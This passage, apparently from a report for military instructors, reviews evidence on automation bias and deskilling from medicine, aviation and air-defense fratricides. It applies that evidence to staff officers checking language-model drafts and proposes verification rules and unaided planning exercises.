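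One remedy is to have the software mark more places so that it misses fewer cancers, but AuntMinnie reports that cases with four or more prompts took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases. This could reveal that an update had made the software worse, though it would not help a radiologist with the image in front of her.

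### How hard the check is

Verification complexity is how much mental work it takes to check whether an aid is right. It is low for a fire warning but higher for a recommended drug dose, because a doctor may have to look up the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines and keep them all in mind.

Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed experiments from several fields in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found automation bias even in people who had only one task. Most of those tasks involved diagnosis and were hard to verify. Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing the mental load on users. But they warn that few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group, so the link between verification difficulty and automation bias is plausible but not firmly established.

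Two prescribing experiments show how checking can fail in a clinic. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), participants could look up drug references before prescribing. Fewer opened the relevant references when the software was wrong than when they had no software, and those who spent less time on the references made more errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both omission and commission errors, but neither interruptions nor a more complex task made them more common. The finding on complexity doesn't contradict the review, because a complex task can still have a simple check. The paper also concludes that attempts to encourage verification have had little success so far.

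An instructor might get further by changing what officers have to verify. Checking the claim "The column will have sufficient fuel" could require an officer to find three tables and do a calculation. If the draft instead gives the fuel needed, the fuel in the depot, and a document and page for each, he can check it in a few minutes. Officers can ask a language model for drafts in this form. The draft may include a made-up page number, but whoever looks it up will notice.

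### Sources that overlap

Someone who consults a second source still has to decide how much it should change his mind. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 227 radiologists estimated the probability that patients had various chest conditions. In different parts of the experiment, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had used only the X-ray. The researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinions of five chest specialists.

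The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions improved their performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. Showing them the clinical history did improve their performance, presumably because it contained information that the X-ray did not.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines the evidence perfectly. In simplified form, their model is

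*log(final odds) = w · log(AI evidence) + v · log(own odds)*

where the AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's result is if the patient has the condition than if not. A perfect reasoner has *w* = *v* = 1 and counts only what the AI's result adds to his own information. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own information, but also treated the two as independent.

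These two mistakes don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray leads a radiologist to put the odds of disease at 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The AI reports the same disease, and its report is three times as likely in patients who have it as in patients who don't. If the AI's evidence were independent, the odds would rise to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. But if the AI responded to the same shadow, the odds should stay at 3 to 1. A radiologist who treats the report as independent but gives it half weight multiplies his odds by the square root of three. He ends up at about 5.2 to 1, or 84 percent, which is too confident even though he discounted the AI.

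Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the AI more weight than one's own information, and they found the opposite on average. This doesn't contradict the mammography results, because someone can underweight an AI's probabilities over hundreds of cases and still search less carefully when another AI marks nothing. The radiologists had seen the AI's test results and 50 worked examples before they began, so an ordinary introduction to the tool did not prevent either mistake.

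The researchers calculate that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI, so training them to do this might be valuable. The result about clinical history is the useful one for staff officers. An officer who knows something the model was never given, perhaps from a phone call to the unit at the bridge, adds more than one who rereads the model's attachments.

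### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything, so officers need a rule for choosing. Let *p* be the chance that a statement is wrong and *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one. Let *L* be the loss that finding it would avoid, and *c* the cost of the check. Without the check, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, because the staff pays for the check every time and some errors still get through. The check is therefore worth making if

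*p·d·L > c*

If an estimate has a 5 percent chance of containing an error that would waste 40 staff hours, and a check would find 80 percent of such errors, it is worth spending up to 0.05 × 0.80 × 40 = 1.6 staff hours on the check.

Officers will rarely know *p* for a language model, but they can calculate how high it must be for a check to be worthwhile. With the same *d* and *L*, a 15-minute check is worthwhile if *p* is more than 0.25 / (0.80 × 40), or about 1 in 130. An officer therefore doesn't need to know whether the model is wrong once in 20 times or once in 50, because the check is worth making in both cases.

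The rule also helps with a long draft. Suppose each statement has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and a five-minute check would find 90 percent of errors. Checking a statement is then worthwhile if an error in it would lose more than about nine hours. This probably rules out checking most of the background paragraphs, but not the statements about the bridge, the fuel and the start time. An omission has no sentence to check, so the officer can treat "this list of constraints is complete" as one more statement, which is often more likely to be wrong than the rest.

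The hardest number to estimate is *d*, the share of errors a check finds, because using the aid may lower it. The British readers found 71 percent of certain cancers when reading alone, but 39 percent when using an AI that had missed them. If officers' detection rate fell in the same proportion, the check on the 40-hour error would find only about 44 percent of errors and be worth 53 minutes instead of 96. A headquarters should therefore measure *d* with officers who have already seen the model's answer.

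A second check is worth less than the first. If the check that catches 80 percent of errors finds nothing, the chance of an error falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent, and another equally good, independent check is worth only 20 minutes. Opening the same document again is worth almost nothing. False alarms also reduce a check's value. If 2 percent of correct statements fail the check and each false alarm wastes ten hours, the first check is worth about 1.4 hours instead of 1.6.

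Staff hours are a poor measure of deaths, so an officer shouldn't refuse to check whether a building is a hospital because the product comes to 12 minutes. When lives are at stake, the rule is more useful for deciding which checks to make first. *L* should account for time limits, since learning about the bridge after the trucks have left avoids much less of the loss.

### Judging before seeing the answer

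People can create an extra source by writing down their own answer before they see the aid's. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested this in two experiments in which people searched mammograms with computer marks. People who searched first, then saw the marks and confirmed or changed their answer, missed fewer cancers than people who had the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. They also missed fewer cancers than people who searched first but could choose whether to look at the marks.

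Knowing the marks were coming did not seem to make people search carelessly, as some earlier researchers had worried it would. Searching first did have a small drawback when the marks were correct, because people who did so missed 11 percent of cancers, while those who had the marks throughout missed 6 percent. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* also describes earlier work in which over-reliance was particularly strong when marks appeared with the image instead of after an initial decision.

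The order mattered less in a trial with a language model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US clinicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared their reasoning with its own. Some saw the model's analysis before answering, and others answered first.

| Result | AI first | Clinician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (75% with conventional resources only) | 85% | 82% |
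| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Sampled cases in which the model's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses | 3% | 48% |

The three-point difference in scores could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. But the model alone scored nearly 90 percent, and the researchers had not added errors to its answers. Following such accurate advice usually helps, so the trial provides little evidence about which order protects people when the model is wrong.

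The last row of the table covers clinicians who answered first and then gave their answers to the model, which was supposed to analyze the case independently. In nearly half of the sampled cases, the model's list included everything the clinician had proposed. Everett and colleagues suggest that the model had anchored on the clinician's input. An officer should therefore write his judgment where the model can't read it, and compare it with the model's answer himself.

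The officer's own judgment can be a rough estimate rather than a complete plan. In the truck exercise, an officer who had written that the move would take between 10,000 and 14,000 liters of fuel would have had a reason to question the draft's 9,000. Writing down a range takes a minute or two, and he can't adjust it afterward to agree with the model.

### Ratings from other models

Another check is to have several language models rate an answer. Qazi and colleagues tried this with 72 physicians trained to use AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had added serious errors to three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

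According to the trial registration by Qazi and colleagues, the traffic light depended on the average confidence of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. It was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent. With a benchmark accuracy of 90 percent, for example, ratings of 95, 90 and 70 would average 85 and produce a red light. Only Claude and Gemini were independent of the model whose recommendations they were rating.

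Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is encouraging for cues that take a few seconds to read. However, the study is a preprint, and the physicians saw both cues together, so the benefit may have come from the benchmark figure, the traffic light or the combination. The score covers all six cases, so if the whole gain came from the three with errors, it was about 15 points on those.

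The added errors may have made the rating models look better than they would in real use, because none of the models had made those errors. GPT-5.1 may even have been rating a recommendation that contradicted its own answer, which should be easy to mark down. It is less likely to mark down its own mistake. The other two models may share that mistake, as models often did in the study of correlated errors, since developers train them on much of the same public text.

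How reliable a green light is depends on this overlap. Suppose 5 percent of recommendations are wrong and 90 percent of correct ones get a green light. If only 10 percent of the wrong ones also get one, as might happen with planted errors, about 0.6 percent of green recommendations are wrong. If the models share blind spots and 60 percent of the wrong ones get a green light, that figure rises to 3.4 percent. This is still lower than the original 5 percent, but a physician who stops checking because of the green light could easily end up worse off than without it.

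For a headquarters, which documents the models have probably matters more than which company made them. Three models given Monday's stock report will all put the depot's stock at 15,000 liters, while any one of them given Wednesday's report will put it at 8,000. A staff that uses a second model as a check should give it different sources from the first, and should test the arrangement on mistakes the first model has made in real work as well as on planted ones.

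### Following one claim to its source

In a hypothetical case, a draft plan recommends a northern route because the bridge at the mill can carry 70-ton tanks. An officer decides to find out what evidence supports this claim.

1. The draft cites an engineers' report from May 2026. He opens it and finds the figure of 70 tons, so the model has copied it correctly.
2. The report does not describe an inspection. Its authors took the figure from a database of roads and bridges.
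3. The database entry comes from a survey that the civilian road authority carried out in 2019.
4. He looks for later information about the bridge and finds an aerial photograph from last month. A flood has washed away the ground around one of the piers.
5. He asks the engineers to inspect the bridge, which will take them six hours.

An intelligence summary in the same folder also gave 70 tons. The officer might have counted it as confirmation if he hadn't noticed that it used the same database. Four documents, counting the draft, gave the same figure, but they all depended on a single measurement.

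He can use the checking rule to decide how far to go. Suppose the figure has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. Opening the citation takes five minutes and catches 40 percent of errors, and tracing the figure further takes another 20 minutes and catches 40 percent more. With 40 hours at stake, each step is worth 48 minutes when he starts, so he should do both. If neither step finds a problem, the chance of an error falls to about 1 percent. A six-hour inspection certain to find any error would then be worthwhile only if an error would waste more than about 580 hours. A tank in the river would be a greater loss than that. He doesn't need this calculation once he has seen the photograph.

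Information becomes less reliable with age, even if it was recorded correctly. If 3 percent of the bridges in a region close or weaken each year, a bridge that was sound in a survey seven years ago has a 19 percent chance (1 − 0.97⁷) of having closed or weakened since. If a language model quotes that survey accurately, an officer who checks the quotation will find nothing wrong, even if the bridge has changed. Target lists also become outdated, and the consequences are worse because a building that housed soldiers at the last survey may since have become a school.

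A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 has brought this danger into the debate about AI in targeting. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI. But no official findings on the cause of the Minab strike appear to have been published, and it hasn't been established that stale data, AI or automation bias played a role. Instructors shouldn't present the strike as an example of any of these unless an investigation supports that.

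They can teach the precaution without it. For each bridge or building, a plan should give the date somebody last observed it, next to the date of the document the draft cites. For the bridge at the mill, those dates are 2019 and May 2026, and an officer who sees only the later one has little reason to look for a photograph.

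## Practicing without the automation

An officer can check a bridge's capacity by looking it up in a report, but he has to know how to plan to judge whether a whole course of action will work. If he can no longer plan without the software, he is less likely to notice that its plan is bad and less able to replace that plan with his own.

Both abilities affect *c*, the chance that a user ends up right when the aid is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer doubts 70 percent of the aid's wrong plans and can produce a sound alternative to 80 percent of those. Then *c* is 0.56. If lack of practice lowers the two figures to 50 and 60 percent, *c* falls to 0.30. But if the aid is right 90 percent of the time, joint accuracy falls by only 2.6 points, so a headquarters that looks only at its plans' outcomes is unlikely to notice.

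Skill doesn't prevent automation bias by itself. The British mammogram readers, when using AI, missed cancers they had found without it six weeks earlier. Unaided practice can preserve people's ability to catch an error, but they still have to look for it.

### What airline pilots retain

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged 17,844 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. In a NASA simulator, the pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (abandoning a landing and climbing away) with different amounts of automation. A co-pilot working for the experimenters carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

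The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well. On arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from 10 percent of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2 percent on autopilot, though the difference could be due to chance. They did worst in the missed approach, where they failed to meet 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flying conditions. Casner and colleagues call this "rustiness". Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make.

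Navigation caused more serious problems. The flight computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new point along the route. Without it, pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and charts, a skill they had all learned early in training but no longer practiced.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
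| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading afterward | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made no navigation errors. The others generally remembered how to operate the equipment but made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

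The experimenters also secretly disabled the instrument-failure warnings and then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, which still worked. The other five all strayed from their altitude. Pilots who had practiced handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training did no better, perhaps because they had practiced only a few familiar failures.

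Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills by following what the computer does instead of thinking about something else. But the study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who daydream may also be less careful in general.

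The study has no earlier scores for these pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them before and after four months without flying. According to Casner and colleagues, the pilots' hand–eye skills had lasted surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

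### Hand-flying rules and simulator checks

In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on routine flights when conditions were suitable. Ong and colleagues give low workload and good weather as examples of such conditions. The FAA's 2022 guidance on flightpath management also supports hand flying, but neither document sets a minimum number of hours.

Simulator practice is compulsory for airline pilots. The FAA rule that introduced full-stall training also requires them to practice flying instrument departures and arrivals by hand and flying with unreliable airspeed readings. Ong and colleagues put the European Union's requirement at 48 simulator hours every three years, or 16 a year. The pilots in the 747 study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. With 16 simulator hours a year, they would spend about one hour in 40 in the simulator.

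These rules seem better suited to preserving control skills than navigation skills, because a pilot can fly an arrival by hand while a map display shows him where he is. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 study at least sometimes turned off the autopilot but left the flight director on, so the computer still determined what to do and the pilot only moved the controls. Casner and colleagues doubt that this maintains instrument scanning skills. They recommend more practice in navigation and diagnosis, possibly on desktop simulators. Similarly, an officer who edits a language model's draft practices editing but may get little practice in planning.

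### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. The centers were in a trial that switched the software on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it.

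The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main comparison is between examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and those done without it in the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

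Detection without AI fell by 6.0 points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms.

However, the study was observational, and the centers became busier at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment did not capture, and the records lacked a reason for more than a third of the examinations. The two centers with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

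Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI makes doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, a problem that would need a different remedy from lost skill.

The paper's detection rates are mainly for adenomas, though an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said it indicates that "AI still spots more cancers overall". The rate with AI was lower than the rate before the centers had AI. It was higher than the rate without AI in the same months, but that difference could easily be chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier randomized trials may have overstated the benefit of AI if using it made doctors worse at the comparison examinations they did without it.

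### Studies that found no decline

A Norwegian trial later found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

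| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. AI had not noticeably helped these doctors, so perhaps they had never relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

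Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients, so any harm might be temporary. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also studied a center where only some examinations used AI, and found no decline in detection without it among 4,712 matched patients over three years. Doctors might have improved over those years anyway, which could have hidden a decline, but the result makes it harder to explain the difference between Poland and Norway by timing alone. A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, and the Polish study is too weak to settle the question by itself.

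Skill loss may also be harmless. In *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Rosenbluth quotes the physician Robert Wachter, who points out that many doctors would struggle to examine a heart the way their predecessors did before the stethoscope. Omer Ahmad, who co-wrote an editorial on the Polish study, replies that AI needs long-term human supervision because its performance can change as the world changes. His argument also applies to the language models that staff officers use.

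### The proposal for unaided practice

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". In 2026, Ong and colleagues proposed several possible solutions based on aviation. They present these as principles to adapt to different clinical settings and do not give a detailed program.

One recommendation is that clinicians who routinely use AI handle a minimum number of cases without it, but the recommendation doesn't specify how many. No trial appears to have compared doctors with and without such a minimum. In the Polish study, doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations without AI after the centers introduced it, which is probably far more unaided practice than any hospital would require. If the decline in detection was a real loss of skill, that much practice did not prevent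 it.

Ong and colleagues also want hospitals to benchmark clinicians by regularly measuring their performance without AI. Britain's diabetic eye-screening program already tests the people who grade its images, but this does not show that testing prevents skill loss. Measuring performance on ordinary patients can take a long time. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 22 percent in one doctor's adenoma detection rate, a hospital would need about 800 colonoscopies before and 800 after. A hospital could detect a decline sooner by using a set of test images with known diagnoses and many abnormal cases.

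Hospitals could also monitor how often clinicians agree with the AI. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor agrees with it in 97. The doctor disagreed only three times, so he must have accepted at least seven of the ten wrong answers. This calculation requires knowing the AI's error rate, and it does not show whether the doctor would have done better alone.

The third part of the proposal is scenario-based training in which the AI fails, followed by a debriefing. This part has the best support, because experiencing failures made people check more in the Berlin simulation, though most of them were engineering students. Ong and colleagues would also introduce "surprise breaks", in which clinicians work without the AI. These could show whether clinicians are ready to take over, but nobody appears to have tested whether they prevent automation bias.

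### Which skills expose a bad plan

No published study appears to have measured whether military planners or intelligence analysts become worse at unaided work after using a language model. Instructors therefore have to rely on evidence from pilots and doctors, whose work differs from planning. Pilots retained their hand–eye skills best, but planning hardly uses those skills. Planning is more like the navigation tasks, because an officer has to keep track of where units are, what comes next and what each step depends on.

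| Planning skill | Flaw that it could expose | Unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating time, fuel and capacity | Ammunition arrives two hours after the attack begins | Estimate a move from a map and planning tables |
| Reading terrain | The route takes tanks through a marsh | Mark the ground that tanks can't cross |
| Putting tasks in order | Infantry cross a minefield before the engineers clear it | Arrange 12 tasks and state what each depends on |
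| Anticipating the enemy | A column waits within range of enemy artillery | Play the enemy against a finished plan |
| Recognizing what is missing | The plan has no way to evacuate the wounded | List what the plan needs before reading it |

An officer who has lost one of these skills may still have the others, so instructors should score each skill separately. An officer who can no longer estimate fuel consumption, for example, needs practice with planning tables and could waste a day on a general exercise.

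### An unaided planning exercise

In the first part of the exercise, officers would each have three hours to write a course of action from a folder of source documents. They could use maps, tables and a calculator, but not a language model. Instructors would record which constraints each officer found, how accurate the estimates were, and whether the plan would work.

Writing a plan is not the same as noticing a flaw in somebody else's, so the officer would then review two sets of finished plans. Each set would contain 12 serious flaws, as well as plans with no serious flaws. He would review one set alone and the other with a written assessment from a language model that calls every plan sound. Half of the class would have the assessment with the first set and half with the second, in case one set is harder. These are invented results for three officers:

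| Officer | Flaws found alone | Flaws found with the model's assessment | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | No obvious problem |
| B | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 | Automation bias |
| C | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | Lack of planning skill |

If B and C were tested only with the model, they would get the same score, although they need different training. B can recognize the flaws, so he might benefit from judging each plan before he reads the assessment. C needs to practice planning, because telling him to distrust the model won't teach him what is wrong with the plan. With only 12 flaws, luck can easily change a score by two or three, so instructors should repeat the test before drawing conclusions about one officer. They should also count the sound plans each officer rejects.

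The studies of pilots don't show how often planners should practice. In the 1971 experiment, cognitive flying skills had deteriorated after four months, so an annual exercise may be too infrequent. A headquarters could start with half a day every three months, or about 1 percent of an officer's working time, and adjust the interval based on the scores.

### Officers who have never planned unaided

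In *AI in Military Education*, Augier and Porchia apply three terms from medicine to military personnel who use AI. Deskilling is losing a skill, never-skilling is failing to develop it, and mis-skilling is learning to do the task wrongly because of AI. They warn that people who rely on AI for planning may get too little experience with ambiguous and complex problems. They base this warning on research in other professions, not on measurements of military planners.

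An experienced planner whose skill has declined has probably seen many plans fail and may recognize a bad one before he can explain what is wrong with it. He can also usually relearn a skill faster than he first learned it. A new officer who has always started from a model's draft may not know when a step is missing. If the model regularly allows too little time for refueling, he may come to see that as normal.

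Evidence about experts can't show that new officers will be safe. Casner and colleagues warn that their encouraging result for hand flying holds only if pilots mastered it to begin with. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so their results don't show what happens to people who learn with AI from the start. These doctors found polyps in more patients while using AI, but the trial did not show that they had become better without it.

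Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' access to clinical AI until they have basic competence. A staff college could do the same by requiring students to produce several sound plans without a language model before allowing them to use one. Students would still need to learn to use the model, since they will probably have it in their next job.

Instructors can compare an experienced officer's score with his earlier results, but a new officer has none. Staff colleges may still have exercises and graded plans from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If they had current students do some of those exercises without a language model, and had the same instructors grade the old and new plans without knowing the dates, they could see whether new officers plan as well as earlier ones did.

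## What has been measured on military users

Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from pilots, doctors and students. Soldiers might behave differently because they work under orders, practice for emergencies and expect an enemy to deceive them. The US armed forces have used highly automated air-defense weapons since the 1980s, and official inquiries have closely examined the cases in which crews shot down the wrong aircraft. Experiments on military users are more recent and much rarer.

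### Patriot and AEGIS

CSET compares how the Army has used Patriot and how the Navy has used AEGIS, two very similar systems. Both detect aircraft and missiles by radar, follow each one as a track, and guide missiles toward the tracks that the crew or the computer decides to engage. Both can also identify tracks automatically and, in their most automatic setting, fire at anything that meets set criteria unless somebody stops them.

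| Practice | Army, Patriot | Navy, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement by default, under guidance from 2002 | People decide, though they can switch on automatic functions |
| Who identifies a track | Two people in a van, sometimes with little experience | Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors |
| What training emphasized | Drills, quick reactions and trust in the system | The equipment can fail, and the crew is responsible |

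The Navy's skepticism of its identification equipment doesn't always protect friendly aircraft. A 1991 training manual quoted by CSET warns sailors that the equipment may be faulty and tells them to have other aircraft investigate. But if time is short and no correct reply arrives, they must assume that the contact is an enemy.

### The Patriot fratricides of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and almost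 certainly stopped every one.

The board found that the radio system for recognizing friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries were also poorly connected to other air-defense systems, so a crew might have to rely almost entirely on its own radar. The Army had set Patriot up to work largely automatically and had trained its operators to trust the software.

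The board accepted that a heavy missile attack would call for such a design. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that campaign, more than 4,000 for every missile Patriot engaged. If the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, and 31 percent of its reports would be wrong. If the enemy had fired 1,000 missiles, the same four mistakes would be only 0.4 percent of the reports. Training that produces the right amount of trust for one war can therefore produce far too much for another, even with the same software.

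Complete reliance on automation is sometimes right. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb and a pilot who corrects it makes a crash more likely. The pilots still have to monitor the launch.

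Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the 2003 errors to decisions the Army had made years earlier. He worked on an Army Research Laboratory project whose staff read the classified inquiries, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but the Army neither fully corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. It also put inexperienced people in key positions. Crews thought they were ready for combat because they were good at the drills. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

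The crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, so it is debatable whether they showed automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that the term applies only when the user has access to evidence that contradicts the machine. They would also exclude mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload. They still treat the Patriot incidents as automation bias, on the ground that operators had noticed errors in some displays. But the radio check that should have contradicted the computer was itself unreliable, and a crew that had spotted a faulty display might still not have known which track was false.

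The Army has had trouble improving the training. Hawley's team observed a 2006 test of software meant to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. The test crews had completed their training events without reaching the required performance, and fratricides similar to those of 2003 were still frequent. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, reported after another upgrade in 2013 that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. These findings don't show that better training would fail, because the crews apparently never received it. In a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Hawley warns that newer automation will leave people with a role just as hard to prepare for.

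Hawley's explanation of the fratricides is plausible, but an inquiry that starts from an accident can't measure how much the training contributed. He points out that two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 percent, were fratricides. To calculate a commission rate, the share of the computer's wrong classifications that crews followed, we would need to know how often it misclassified a friendly aircraft, including the times when a crew stopped the engagement. With two fratricides, the rate would be 5 percent if the computer had misclassified friendly aircraft 40 times, but 100 percent if it had done so only twice. The published summaries don't give the number of misclassifications, and the Defense Science Board concedes that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes.

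### The USS Vincennes

In July 1988, the Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and intelligence had suggested an attack was likely that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the shootdown as a case of under-reliance. It says that AEGIS correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. CSET also says that the system identified the aircraft correctly, but adds that the crew did not seem to recognize the information. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found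 that the crew had misinterpreted the system's data on altitude, speed and bearing. The crew concluded that the aircraft was descending toward them at the speed of a fighter, when it was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor.

A crew that reads a correct answer but rejects it might benefit from learning how reliable the system is, while a crew that misreads the altitude needs practice in reading numbers under stress, perhaps with a second person reading them back. The inquiry's findings fit misreading better than rejection. They resemble the results of the Berlin simulation, in which some students opened the right readings but misremembered them.

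The captain also depended on what his crew told him. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the inquiry faulted an officer for not adequately verifying information he passed to the captain. A commander whose briefing draws on a language model's summary is in a similar position, since he can't tell whether a mistake came from the model or from the officer presenting it.

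CSET uses Patriot and AEGIS to show that an organization can err by favoring either the machine or its crew. The cases support that, but they can't show which service had better training. The Army and the Navy were fighting different enemies, 15 years apart, with different amounts of time to decide. The 1991 Navy manual also appeared after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is not direct evidence of what that crew had learned. Comparing the effects of training requires people who face the same decisions and, preferably, random assignment to the training.

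### Nine countries and a curve

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Participants then received advice and could change their answer. The study used representative samples in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and surveyed city residents in China and Russia.

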